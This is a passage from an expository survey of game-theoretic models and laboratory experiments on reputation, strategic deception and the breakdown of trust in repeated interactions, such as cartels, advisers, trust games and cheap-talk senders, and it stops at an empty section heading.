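Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, analyze a model similar to Kreps and Wilson's. A trade union board chooses a chairman each year for five years. A dull candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. A talented one is worth 1 if he follows a moderate policy and 0 if he follows a radical one. The board believes there is a one-in-three chance that he is a moderate at heart. As chairman, a radical earns 3 from the radical policy and 2 from the moderate one. Out of office, he earns 1 from radical politics and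 0 from acting moderate.

For a single year, the board would choose the dull candidate. Over five years, there is an equilibrium in which it starts with the talented one and keeps him for at least four. If he is a radical, he acts as a moderate for three years, is equally likely to act as a moderate or a radical in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth. The board learns nothing from the first three years, because both types behave identically. If he still acts as a moderate in the fourth year, the board's belief that he is one rises to one half, and it reappoints him with probability one half. This makes a radical indifferent between the two policies in year four. Acting as a radical earns him 3 that year and 1 in year five, while acting as a moderate earns him 2 that year and then either 3 or 1 with equal chances.

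Adding years to this game only lengthens the period of good behaviour at the start. If the board thought there was a 1% chance the candidate was a real moderate, a radical would be certain to behave until seven years remained, whether the whole game lasted ten years or a hundred.

The radical chairman misleads the board about his type, but the board benefits from the pretence. It gets three good years from a man it would never have appointed if it had known his politics. Salonen and Wiberg point out that certainty would make both sides worse off, because they could no longer cooperate.

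The spymaster's game has no such joint benefit to protect. Ettinger and Jehiel note that an enemy gains nothing from passing as a truth-teller forever and wants the reputation only to exploit it when the stakes are high.

### When honest people make mistakes

A single false report proves that the sender is an enemy only if friends never send one, but honest people often have imperfect information. Suppose an honest forecaster is wrong 10% of the time and a manipulator is wrong half the time. If an investor initially thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be either, one wrong forecast lowers the investor's belief that the forecaster is honest to 17%, and one correct forecast raises it to 64%. After one wrong forecast, three correct ones in a row bring the belief back to 54%.

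Trust can now recover, but honest forecasters can lose it too. One in a hundred honest forecasters will get her first two forecasts wrong, and the investor will then think there is only a 4% chance that she is honest.

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's model to study insiders and financial gurus. They found that when private information is noisy, opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out. Opportunists still have to limit how often they lie, because the public grows suspicious of anyone who is wrong more often than honest sources are.

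In both of these models, a friend reports what she believes. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let her choose what to report and found that she may lie to protect her reputation. In one of his examples, an investor consults a financial adviser who either shares his interests or wants to unload surplus stock. Suppose the investor thinks the two types are equally likely. A good adviser's information is right 90% of the time and she reports it sincerely, while a bad one always says "buy". If the adviser says "buy" and the stock does badly, the investor's belief that she is good falls from 50% to 9%. Even if the stock does well, his belief falls slightly, to 47%, because good advisers say "buy" less often than bad ones do, so she can improve her reputation only by saying "don't buy".

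A good adviser who expects to give important advice later may therefore say "don't buy" about a stock she likes. The investor will allow for this, so "don't buy" becomes less informative. In Morris's model, if she cares enough about her future influence, the investor learns nothing from her current advice. This happens even though she wants what he wants and cares about her reputation only so that he will listen to her good advice later. Morris also identifies two benefits of reputational concerns. Bad advisers give less biased advice, and the investor learns something about whether his adviser is good or bad.

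Customers' access to a seller's record also matters. Özyurt (2017), in *Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets*, studies an expert, such as a repairman, who may recommend unnecessary work. Suppose 60% of customers don't need the work, and a needed repair gains a customer as much as an unneeded one costs. If customers think there is at least a one-in-three chance that the repairman is honest by nature, they will accept his recommendation, even though a dishonest one would recommend the work to everybody. If they think the chance is lower, a dishonest repairman can deceive them only if he tells the truth often enough.

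More informative reviews always help the customers. A dishonest repairman whose reputation is below the threshold also wants them, because they let him build his reputation faster, but once he is above the threshold he prefers less informative reviews. Özyurt finds that he is extremely unlikely to exploit one-time customers for long, even when they see his record imperfectly.

A repairman's long-term customer may be worse off than one-time customers who share reviews. The repairman can offer her a long stretch of honest service in return for overlooking an occasional deception, and she may accept because leaving would gain her nothing. He can't make one-time customers the same offer because they don't benefit from a promise about the future.

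### When every type feels tempted

Özyurt's honest repairman is never tempted. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, drops this assumption. His seller meets a new buyer in each round, and every buyer can see how she treated the earlier ones. If a buyer doesn't trust her, both get nothing. If he does, she earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is her private cost of high effort and lies between 0 and 1. The buyer gains b from high effort and loses c from low effort, so he trusts her only if he thinks the chance of high effort is at least γ = c/(b + c). Every type of seller would rather betray a buyer who has trusted her, and the temptation is stronger for those with a higher θ.

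Suppose b and c are equal, so buyers want at least a 50% chance of high effort, and the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. If she could visibly bind herself to high effort in exactly half of all rounds, chosen at random, buyers would always trust her and she would earn 1 − θ/2 on average. Without that power, Pei shows that a very patient seller can earn at most about

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁)

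where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers consider possible, here 0.2.

| Seller's cost | Best payoff if buyers know her cost | Best payoff if her cost is private | Payoff with a binding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

When buyers know the seller's cost, she can't earn more than 1 − θ. Buyers trust her only when there is some chance of high effort, so high effort must be one of her best choices whenever they trust her. She would therefore earn just as much by choosing it every time, and that earns her at most 1 − θ.

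The low-cost seller gains nothing from keeping her cost private, because there is no better type for her to imitate. The high-cost seller gains a lot, because buyers who think she may be the low-cost type trust her in some rounds when she gives low effort.

Both sellers still earn less than they would with a commitment, because buyers see the seller's actions but not the probabilities behind them. If a low-cost seller could earn more by always giving low effort, she would do so. To keep her willing to mix high and low effort, buyers must sometimes withhold their trust, and in this example they can trust her only eight ninths of the time. This fraction is the second factor in the formula, and it reduces the high-cost seller's payoff too. If the lowest possible cost were close to zero, buyers would have to withhold hardly any trust, and the high-cost seller could earn nearly 0.70.

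Pei also proves that no type can earn its best payoff by behaving the same way in every round, even if it chooses at random with fixed odds. If the low-cost seller were always indifferent between high and low effort, the high-cost seller, who finds high effort harder, would always choose low effort. Buyers would recognise this after a limited number of rounds and stop trusting her, and she would earn almost nothing. If instead the high-cost seller were always indifferent, the low-cost seller would always choose high effort, so the first instance of low effort would reveal the high-cost type. After that she could earn at most 0.40 per round, well below the 0.62 she can otherwise reach.

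In the equilibria that Pei constructs, both types of seller start by mixing high and low effort, but the low-cost type gives high effort more often. High effort improves a seller's reputation and low effort damages it, so a high-cost seller can betray a buyer, rebuild her reputation and betray another. A single betrayal would expose Sobel's enemy, but it doesn't expose her, because the low-cost seller sometimes betrays buyers too. If the high-cost seller betrays buyers too often, however, this phase ends sooner and she does worse afterwards.

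*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020), an earlier version of the paper, also shows a limit on how often each type can betray buyers in the seller's best equilibria. With the numbers above, the low-cost seller gives high effort at least half of the times that buyers trust her, and the high-cost seller at most half. A seller with a cost in between would give high effort almost exactly half of those times.

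These are the best outcomes for the seller, but the model also has equilibria in which buyers never trust her and she earns nothing.

### Reputations for acting at the right moment

Pei's buyers can always recognize a betrayal. In other cases, the same act is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and outsiders can't tell which it was. Luo and Wolitzky's *Marginal Reputation* (2025) uses an example from Thomas Schelling, who wrote that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if stopping brings safety.

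Suppose a state wants its neighbours to believe that it fights when it detects an attack and at no other time. They can see when it has fought, but not what it detected. If it has fought in half of all rounds, it may have been responding to attacks or fighting at random. A neighbour that believes it was responding to attacks should leave it alone, but one that believes it was fighting at random might as well attack.

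Luo and Wolitzky find that the answer depends on when fighting lowers the state's payoff more. In their example, the state's payoff from staying peaceful is 1 after a calm signal and y after a sign of attack, while its payoff from fighting is x after a calm signal and 0 after a sign of attack. Fighting therefore lowers its payoff by 1 − x after a calm signal and by y after a sign of attack. If y is smaller than 1 − x, a state that will fight a given number of times would rather do so after signs of attack. Neighbours who see it fight with the right frequency can then conclude that it is fighting on the right occasions. A patient state can build the reputation it wants, as long as its neighbours initially see some chance that it automatically fights on those occasions.

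If fighting hurts the state less in calm times, this inference fails. Suppose the state's signals are 90% accurate and y is 0.3. With x = 0.4, a very patient state earns at least about 0.90 per round in every equilibrium, as much as it would earn if it could bind itself to the rule. But with x = 0.9, it earns only about 0.37 if neighbours think it is very unlikely to follow the rule automatically.

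Luo and Wolitzky call a strategy confound-defeating if a player would do strictly worse by taking the same actions just as often but on different occasions. Even with such a strategy, the state may fail to build its reputation if neighbours think it could well be a type that fights just as often but at random.

A chef faces the same problem when customers can tell how carefully she cooks but not how fresh the day's fish is. She wants a reputation for taking care when the fish is good, and she can build one if careful cooking is harder for her when the fish is bad.

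Cheap talk never meets the condition, because lying is in itself no worse for the sender than telling the truth. Consider a broker who has recommended four out of ten investments. She earns the same commission on every sale, so she has no reason of her own to prefer the best four. If new clients can see her past recommendations but not how the investments turned out, they can't tell whether she picked the best four or picked at random. Luo and Wolitzky show that this can change if recommending a bad investment is even slightly worse for her than recommending a good one. If she is patient, she can then build a reputation for honest recommendations even though her clients never learn whether any particular one was true.

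## Theory: when suspected deception ends cooperation

A client who doubts her broker can only discount what the broker tells her. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats, which can keep both cooperating. But if they can't see each other's moves clearly, they will sometimes stop cooperating with a partner who did nothing wrong.

### The threat to stop

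In Farrell and Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, mutual high effort pays each player 7 points a round, mutual low effort pays 6, and slacking while the other works pays 8. If both use the trigger strategy and never forgive a defection, slacking gains a player one point today and costs one point in every later round. The later points are together worth δ/(1 − δ), so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, give the general condition:

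δ > (b − a)/(b − d)

Here a is the payoff when both cooperate, b is the payoff from cheating a partner who cooperates, and d is the payoff when neither cooperates.

The condition assumes perfect monitoring, meaning each player sees exactly what the other did. Players who are patient enough then never cheat, so they never have to carry out the threat.

### When bad luck looks like a lie

Now suppose Ben can judge Ana's reports only by how well each job paid, and he ends the partnership for good if a job pays badly enough. Cooperation is worth v to Ana in each round, and lying to Ben gives her a one-time gain of g. The partnership ends with probability q after a lie and with probability ε after an honest report.

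If Ana is always honest, she earns v now, and with probability 1 − ε she is in the same position one round later. The partnership's value to her, V, therefore satisfies V = v + δ(1 − ε)V, which gives

V = v/(1 − δ(1 − ε))

A lie lowers the partnership's chance of surviving the round from 1 − ε to 1 − q. Ana therefore stays honest if the gain from lying is no larger than the future income she puts at risk:

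g ≤ δ(q − ε)V

With v = 1, g = 2, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the partnership is worth about 6.9 to Ana, and she stays honest if a lie ends it at least 37% of the time. Without false alarms, it would be worth 10, and 22% would be enough. False alarms weaken Ben's threat because Ana has less to lose and may lose it even if she tells the truth.

With these numbers, the partnership lasts 20 rounds on average and has only an 8% chance of surviving 50, although Ana never lies. Ben knows she has no reason to lie, so he correctly attributes the poor pay to bad luck, and he trusts her as much when he leaves as he did at the start. He leaves because they both expect a bad result to end the partnership, and from then on they are in a babbling equilibrium. If they both expected him to overlook every bad result, Ana would lie.

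### Price wars that nobody provoked

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, describe a cartel with the same problem. Several firms sell an identical product and agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. They all see the market price, but it falls both when a firm produces more than it agreed to and when demand happens to be weak.

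The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all raise their output to the level they would choose as ordinary competitors. They keep it there for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and then restrict it again. If Ben used the same rule and stopped working with Ana for T − 1 rounds after each bad result, and she earned nothing in those rounds, the partnership would be worth

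V = v/(1 − δ + ε(δ − δᵀ))

This is more than before, because she can look forward to the partnership starting again.

As in Ana's case, nobody cheats. Each firm can work out what the others will do, so it knows that a low price means only that demand was weak. The firms start a price war anyway, because a firm can't gain by limiting its output while the others expand theirs. If they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to overproduce in normal periods. They may also accept less than the full monopoly profit in those periods, since a smaller temptation to cheat allows shorter and rarer price wars.

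In Green and Porter's numerical example, the firms see a price every week, and each week there is a 2.5% chance that weak demand sets off a ten-week price war. That makes about one price war a year. The numbers are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars hold a cartel together. Economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart, and some argued that regulators could leave an industry alone if it kept having them. Green and Porter admit that the model applies directly to few industries, because it requires stable conditions and firms that know each other's costs and can vary only their output.

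### How harshly to punish

Suppose a job pays badly 5% of the time if Ana is honest and 60% of the time if she lies. Very bad pay is rarer, at 1% if she is honest and 33% if she lies. With v, g and δ as before, each of these responses keeps her honest:

| Ben's response | Average run of cooperation | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves for good after bad pay | 20 rounds | 6.9 |
| Stops for seven rounds after bad pay | 20 rounds | 8.1 |
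| Leaves for good after bad pay, but overlooks half of the cases | 40 rounds | 8.2 |
| Leaves for good after very bad pay only | 100 rounds | 9.2 |

Leaving for good after every bad result is harsher than necessary. Ben can instead come back after a while or overlook some bad results at random, and the two methods work about equally well. If he stopped for only six rounds, Ana would gain by lying.

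If he makes the punishment only just severe enough, Ana's average payoff per round is

v − g/(q/ε − 1)

The ratio q/ε is how many times more likely the bad sign is after a lie than after an honest report. For bad pay it is 12, which gives Ana 0.82 per round, or 8.2 in total. Ben can't improve on this by punishing bad pay more or less harshly while keeping her honest. He can improve on it only by reacting to a sign that is stronger evidence of lying. The ratio for very bad pay is 33, so he does better to punish severely, but only after very bad pay, which is rarer.

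The economist David Pearce made the same point about cartels in a 1992 passage that appears in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010). Firms could let a wider range of prices trigger a milder price war, but this generally lowers their profits because the wider range makes it harder to tell cheating from honest behaviour.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* (2024) show that if a false alarm ends cooperation forever, the players' average payoff per round falls towards zero as they become more patient. Ana's average is 0.69 when δ is 0.9, 0.17 when δ is 0.99 and 0.02 when δ is 0.999. Cooperation is bound to break down eventually, and the more patient she is, the more weight she gives to the later rounds, in which she earns nothing. The slides recommend a "tolerant" version in which a random device that both players can see determines which bad signs they ignore. At δ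 = 0.99, Ben could overlook about 21 of every 22 cases of bad pay and still keep Ana honest, and she would earn 0.82 per round again.

Partners can also look for better evidence. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) give the example of two firms that each know only their own sales. If the firms charge similar prices, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so a gap between the two figures is more suspicious than a fall in both. In laboratory experiments, people facing noisy signals also often forgive.

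### Breaks in cooperation that carry information

Both partners would be tempted to call off any of these punishments, since both know that nobody lied. But if they could always agree to do so, the threat of punishment would no longer deter lying. Escobar and Llanes (2016), in *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection*, study a different kind of break in cooperation, which occurs when one player's circumstances change and she cannot tell the other. Such a break can leave both players better off than trying to cooperate without interruption.

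Suppose a man and a woman who farm neighboring land share a drainage ditch but aren't on speaking terms. Each spring, each decides whether to clear half of it. If both do, each gains $500, and if only one does, each gains $150. Clearing always costs him $400. It costs her $400 in an ordinary year and $800 in a hard one, and only she knows which it is. Each year has a 90% chance of being the same kind as the one before.

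In ordinary years this is a prisoner's dilemma. They each make $100 if both clear, but either would make $150 by leaving the work to the other. In her hard years, they do better in total if neither clears.

With these numbers, they do best if she clears her half only in ordinary years and he copies what she did the year before. In a hard year, her failure to clear looks like a betrayal, but he learns from it that he should save his money next spring. When conditions improve, she clears her half alone, at a loss of $250, and he joins in a year later. Together they make $80 a year on average. They would make $100 if he always knew her costs, but nothing in the long run if he gave up for good the first time she failed to clear.

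She could abuse this by treating an ordinary year as a hard one. He can't catch her in any single year, but he can track how often she clears her half. If she is honest, she should clear it about nine times in ten after a year in which she cleared it. If she clears it much less often than that, he stops cooperating for good. Escobar and Llanes describe such a player as one who forgives but does not forget. They prove that very patient players can get as close as they like to the best arrangement this way.

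Even patient farmers can't recover the missing $20, because one farmer still learns about each change a year late. If the farmers could talk to each other, patient ones could avoid that loss too. The loss also shrinks when circumstances change less often. If each year had a 99% chance of being followed by another of the same kind, they would make $98.

Escobar and Llanes apply the model to the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did. Commanders sometimes arrived and ordered raids, which the enemy couldn't tell from opportunistic attacks. In the model, the side attacked should either fire back until the attacker stops firing, or fight for a fixed time and then try peace again. Tony Ashworth's 1980 study reports that soldiers treated four to twelve grenades as routine but would probably retaliate against more. This limit fits the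 idea of keeping count, though soldiers could have settled on it by habit, without reasoning as the model assumes.

Competing firms, which usually can't legally discuss prices, may face the same problem. A firm that cuts its price may be cheating, or it may be showing its rival that demand has weakened. In Green and Porter's cartel, by contrast, a price war starts by chance, and firms learn nothing from one another's actions.

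### Stopping and starting again

In the cases so far, both partners saw the same evidence, so they could stop and restart cooperation together. This is harder under private monitoring, where each partner has only an impression of what the other did and doesn't know the other's impression.

Compte and Postlewaite (2010), in *Plausible Cooperation*, imagine two people who exchange gifts. If both put effort into their gifts, each earns 1, and if neither does, each earns 0. If only one does, that player loses L and the other earns 1 + L. A careful gift usually pleases the recipient and a careless one usually disappoints, but either can have the opposite effect, and the giver never learns whether the recipient was pleased.

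In Compte and Postlewaite's model, each player is in a normal or upset mood, and a disappointing gift makes a normal player upset. They study a strategy in which players take trouble over their gifts when normal but not when upset. Even careful gifts sometimes disappoint, so if nothing ever calmed the players down, both would eventually be upset for good. Compte and Postlewaite therefore add an occasional event that both players see and that returns both to a normal mood.

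Suppose 90% of gifts make the right impression and the calming event happens in 30% of rounds. The strategy is then an equilibrium if L is between about 0.38 and 1.29, and both players take trouble in 69% of rounds. If L is above that range, the players save too much by giving careless gifts.

L can also be too small, though the reason is less obvious. A player who receives a disappointing gift doesn't know whether the giver is upset or made an honest mistake. If it was a mistake, retaliating will probably start a quarrel. When she loses little by being generous to someone who is upset, she does better to ignore the disappointment. But if players never took offence, they would have no reason to choose gifts carefully.

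Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last apparent move, fails for a similar reason. Suppose a pleasing gift is enough to calm an upset player and impressions are nearly always right. A rare mistake then sets off a series of reprisals, and the players end up both upset as often as they are both normal. A player who never retaliated would soon calm the other down and earn nearly 1 per round, so neither wants to follow tit-for-tat. Except at one exact level of accuracy, the only equilibrium with these moods is for neither player ever to take any trouble.

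The players can manage without a public event if they are quicker to forgive than to take offence. For example, a disappointing gift might upset them only some of the time, and they might sometimes forget that they were upset. They can also take different roles, so that after a quarrel has cooled, one starts choosing careful gifts again without waiting for a sign, and the other does so after receiving a good one. If both merely calm down at separate, random times, cooperation fails when impressions are accurate enough.

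Cooperation can be hard to start when players don't know each other's type. Harrington and Zhao study two players who may each be patient enough to cooperate or too impatient ever to do so. A patient player would like the other to go first, because cooperating alone leaves a player worse off. Suppose each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is patient, and a patient player has a 30% chance of cooperating in the first round. If neither cooperates in that round, each lowers the estimated chance that the other is patient to 41%. In the equilibria Harrington and Zhao study, patient players never quite give up, but they become less likely to start cooperating the longer they wait. Two patient players may never cooperate, even though neither has deceived the other.

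Sugaya (2011) proved that patient players can generally sustain cooperation under private monitoring, without talking, if each can receive enough different signals. Compte and Postlewaite object that such strategies tend to be so complicated, and so sensitive to the exact odds, that real people could hardly discover them. In their own model, players can't control their moods and choose only how to act in each one. To support this, they cite a 1996 experiment in which an insult raised stress hormones much more in students from the American South than in northerners. The result suggests that people don't choose whether to take offence, but it doesn't show that offence comes and goes by the model's rules.

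### One deceiver in a larger group

Ben can punish Ana without hurting anybody else. Even if Green and Porter's firms suspected one firm in particular, they couldn't punish only that firm, because raising output lowers the price for every member of the cartel.

This makes cooperation fragile in large groups. Suppose ten partners each report on their own jobs, and all of them stop cooperating for good if any job pays badly. With v = 1, g = 2, δ = 0.9 and a 5% chance that an honest partner's job pays badly, each round has a 40% chance of ending cooperation even if everyone is honest. Cooperation then lasts two and a half rounds on average and is worth only 2.2 to each partner. Even if every lie were certain to end cooperation, a liar would gain 2 and lose only 1.2 in future income, so all ten would lie. Under the same assumption, the threat of ending cooperation would deter lying in a group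 of five but not in a group of six. If the group could instead expel only the partner whose job had paid badly and continue without her, each partner would face the same odds as Ana did with Ben, whatever the size of the group.

Strangers who meet in random pairs have a similar difficulty. Michihiro Kandori and Glenn Ellison showed in the 1990s that such strangers can sustain cooperation by contagion. Anyone who meets a defector starts defecting against everybody, and the fear of setting this off deters the first defection. But Ellison noted that a single "crazy" player who always defects would set it off anyway.

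Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that more forgiving strategies can't solve this problem in large anonymous groups. When a rational player starts defecting all the time, the group looks as if it had one more bad apple. If nobody knows how many bad apples there are, the others can't detect the change, so they can't punish her much for it.

They also calculate a limit on how much more constant defectors can earn than the other players. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player is independently a bad apple with the same probability, the limit is the probability of the most likely number of bad apples. In a large group, that is about 0.37 with one bad apple on average, 0.13 with ten, and 0.04 with a hundred. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector always does better than the cooperators around her, so a limit this small allows hardly any cooperation. If each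 player has a fixed chance of being bad, cooperation disappears as the group grows, however patient the rational players are.

An earlier version of the paper, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky 2020), suggests that a community might sustain cooperation by splitting into smaller groups, though members would then miss some profitable trades with people outside their group. Letting players recognise one another doesn't help much if the group is very large relative to their patience.

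Cooperation also depends on the kind of punishment available. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, consider large groups that can identify each member and need voluntary contributions to a public good. If some members never contribute, the group can sustain contributions by penalising those who don't contribute, but not by only paying rewards to those who do.

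## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory so far mostly assumes that players know the odds and draw the right conclusions from them. In a laboratory, the experimenters know every hidden fact, so they can count the lies, see who believes the lies and watch what the partners do next. People in these experiments are better at timing and hiding their own lies than at allowing for the possibility that others are lying.

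### Waiting for the round that matters

Ettinger and Jehiel had students in Paris play a twenty-round version of the spymaster's game. At the end of each round, the receiver learned whether the sender's report had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. A fifth of the senders were computers that always told the truth, and the rest were people with the same incentives as an enemy agent.

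The receivers knew about the computers, but in the main version they didn't know how the human senders earned money. The experimenters gave each human sender a quota of 9, 10 or 11 lies, about half of the sender's reports, and the receivers knew this approximate proportion. Because of the quota, the experiment measures when people choose to lie but provides little evidence about how willing they are to lie at all.

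In the experiment, 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with 14% in equilibrium. They earned an average of 361 points over those five rounds, while senders who lied sooner earned 292. In equilibrium, every tactic that people use must earn the same number of points on average, so the receivers were evidently making a mistake.

Ettinger and Jehiel think that most receivers knew how often human senders lied on average but didn't consider when. Such a receiver assumes that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every round. Each true report then doubles the odds that the sender is a computer, and four of them raise his belief from 20% to 80%:

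0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴) = 0.8

This receiver thinks that even a human sender would lie only half the time, so he is 90% confident that the fifth report is true. A receiver in equilibrium knows that any human sender who has told the truth for four rounds has been waiting to lie in the fifth.

| True reports so far | Belief that the sender is honest: knows only the average | Belief that the sender is honest: equilibrium | Trust in the next report: knows only the average | Trust in the next report: equilibrium |
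|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 60% | 61% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 67% | 69% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 90% | 65% |

The two receivers trust the sender to a similar degree until the fifth round, when the equilibrium receiver's trust drops sharply and the other's keeps rising. If every receiver knew only the average, a sender who waited to lie would earn 441 points over the five rounds, and one who lied in the first round would earn 236.

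The real receivers' trust hardly changed, starting at 67% and reaching only about 71% in the fifth round. Given how the senders behaved, receivers trusted too little in the rounds just before the fifth and too much in the fifth, when a sender with a clean record was more likely to be a person about to lie than a computer.

This average includes two groups that behaved differently. Of the receivers who had heard four true reports, 57% never reduced their trust, even in the fifth round. Another 24% increased their trust until the fourth round and then reduced it. The cautious group earned 695 points over the five rounds, and the trusting group earned 615.

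In Ettinger and Jehiel's model, a quarter of the players on each side reason fully and the rest ignore timing. They chose that share to reproduce the 28%, so matching that figure is little evidence for the model. But with the same share, the model also predicts roughly how many receivers draw back and almost exactly how much they gain by it. The model is less accurate when the game changes. It predicts that about 27% of human senders will wait for the fifth round in every version below.

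| Version of the game | Equilibrium prediction | Senders who waited |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 28% |
| Only 10% of senders are computers | 7.5% | 25% |
| Fifth round counts ten times as much | 18% | 19% |
| Receivers know how senders earn money | 14% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 14% | 5% |

The equilibrium theory predicted that raising the stakes would make waiting more common, but waiting became rarer. Neither theory explains the last row, where senders seem to have lied more or less at random. That version of the game also had no quota of lies, though Ettinger and Jehiel reported in a 2016 draft that dropping the quota from the twenty-round game made little difference.

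Receivers learned from being fooled. Each person played the twenty-round game five times, with a new partner each time. In the last two games, 30% of receivers who had met a sender using this tactic drew back in the fifth round, compared with 3% of those who had never met one. Among receivers who also knew how senders earned money, the figures were 60% and 17%, and by the third game the tactic no longer paid. One person's lie had therefore made receivers warier of senders in general.

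### Lies that nobody can expose

The receivers in Paris could identify every lie afterwards. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2021) let senders choose between lies that might be discovered and lies that never would be.

In each round of their game, a project manager gets three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star. He alone sees them. He tells an investor how many stars he has, and she decides whether to invest her 100 tokens. The computer then turns over one of the three cards at random. If she invested, she ends up with 300 tokens for a star and 30 for a blank. The manager earns 230 tokens if she invests and 30 if she doesn't, whatever the card shows.

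A blank card disproves a claim of three stars, but no card can disprove a claim of two, since a manager with two stars also has a blank. A manager with one star or none can therefore claim two without risking exposure by the next card.

The 162 participants, mainly students in Lyon, played 27 rounds. Some changed partners every round, and others kept the same partner throughout. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each lie when their cards allowed it.

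| Lie | Chance of exposure | Changing partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims three stars, has none | 100% | 28% | 1% |
| Claims three stars, has one | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| Claims three stars, has two | 33% | 42% | 17% |
| Deniable lie | 0% | 52% | 47% |

Keeping the same partner nearly eliminated the two lies most likely to be discovered but had no clear effect on deniable lies. Of the managers with a fixed partner, 47% told only deniable lies and reported three stars only when they had them. Of the managers with changing partners who lied, 9% followed this strategy.

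Managers lied less when they kept the same partner. Overall, false claims fell from 50% with changing partners to 31% with a fixed one. Among managers with no stars, the share who claimed three fell from 25% to 1%, and the share who admitted to having none rose from 30% to 57%. Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people hide their lies better when they have a reputation to protect, which is true of many managers. But managers seem to have replaced most of their risky lies with the truth, while telling deniable lies about as often as before.

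Managers with fixed partners had good reason to avoid being caught in a lie, because investors who caught them invested in the next round only 16% of the time. After a blank card that exposed no lie, investors invested 63% of the time, so they weren't simply reacting to a bad result. The 16% figure comes from few cases, because investors caught only about 13 of the managers with fixed partners. When partners changed, investors invested with the next manager 54% of the time after an exposed lie and 63% after a blank that exposed no lie, a difference that may be due to chance.

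Punishing a liar was expensive. An investor who ignored everything her partner said would still average 165 tokens by investing, against 100 by refusing.

Investors could also have checked whether managers claimed high numbers of stars more often than chance would explain. Three cards contain 1.5 stars on average, but managers with fixed partners claimed an average of 1.8. Escobar and Llanes's farmers would have tracked the claims and stopped cooperating once they exceeded the expected average by too much. The Lyon investors reacted strongly to a proven lie, but an implausible run of high claims had no clear effect on whether they invested. They did become less willing to act on a claim of two stars as the game went on, so they may have grown suspicious without working out which managers to suspect.

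Among managers who had a fixed partner and lied at least once, those who told only deniable lies earned 203 tokens a round, and the others earned 172. The managers chose their own strategies, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap. Investors earned 155 tokens a round with a fixed partner and 152 with changing ones. Tergiman and Villeval estimate that investors would have earned about 165 if they had known the truth. In a separate test where managers couldn't send messages, investors earned 137, so they did better with messages from managers who sometimes lied than with no messages.

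Investors had reason to listen to the claims because many were true. With fixed partners, about three in five claims of two stars were accurate, and investors accepted 73% of them.

### Trust after a broken promise

A partner who lies usually also does harm, so it is hard to tell which of the two the victim resents. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) kept the harm the same in *Promises and lies* and varied only whether the partner also lied.

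In one experiment, 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they thought was another student. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, in which case the sum tripled and the partner decided how much to return. In fact, the experimenters had scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the others. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received a note in which the partner promised to return $12, while the rest received no promise.

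The false promises worked at first. Among participants who received no later message, about 71% of those who had received a promise passed their money in the first two rounds, compared with 45% of those who hadn't. In the third round, the two groups passed equally often. Then the partner began returning half of the money, and people who had only lost money regained their trust faster than people who had also been lied to. The gap was 15 percentage points in round four, 30 in round five and 36 in round six.

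Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. They base this on a curve fitted to rounds three to six and extended beyond them, which predicts a long-run passing rate of 89% without the lies and 52% with them. Each figure comes from about 30 people. The experiment clearly shows that lies slow the recovery, but four rounds are too few to establish that the recovery would stop halfway.

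More of the deceived participants had passed their money early, so more of them had lost it. This could account for some of their later caution. But people who passed early were quicker to trust again, which is evidence against this explanation.

Before the third round, some participants received another note. In one version, the partner promised to return $9 from then on, even in the final round. Among people who had heard no earlier promises, this note raised the share who passed in the third round by 58 percentage points. When the partner had already broken two promises, it raised the share by only about 7 points. The effect of the promise had largely disappeared by the sixth round, when participants could judge the partner by what he had done. An apology made no significant difference, though it neither mentioned the lies nor offered any money back.

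Lying was profitable for the partner at first. The false promises would have earned him $12.92 a round instead of $8.30 in the first two rounds, but $3.31 instead of $5.20 in the next four, leaving him about $1.70 ahead after six rounds. The projected long-run loss is more than $3 a round, so one more round at that rate would have wiped out his gain. Ana faced the same trade-off in the workshop, except that her partner never forgave a lie and these participants partly did.

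People may also retaliate when they discover a lie. Boles, Croson and Murnighan (2000) observed this in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*. In ultimatum bargaining, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who rejects a liar's offer gives up money to get revenge, as the investors in Lyon did.

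### Bad starts and kind lies

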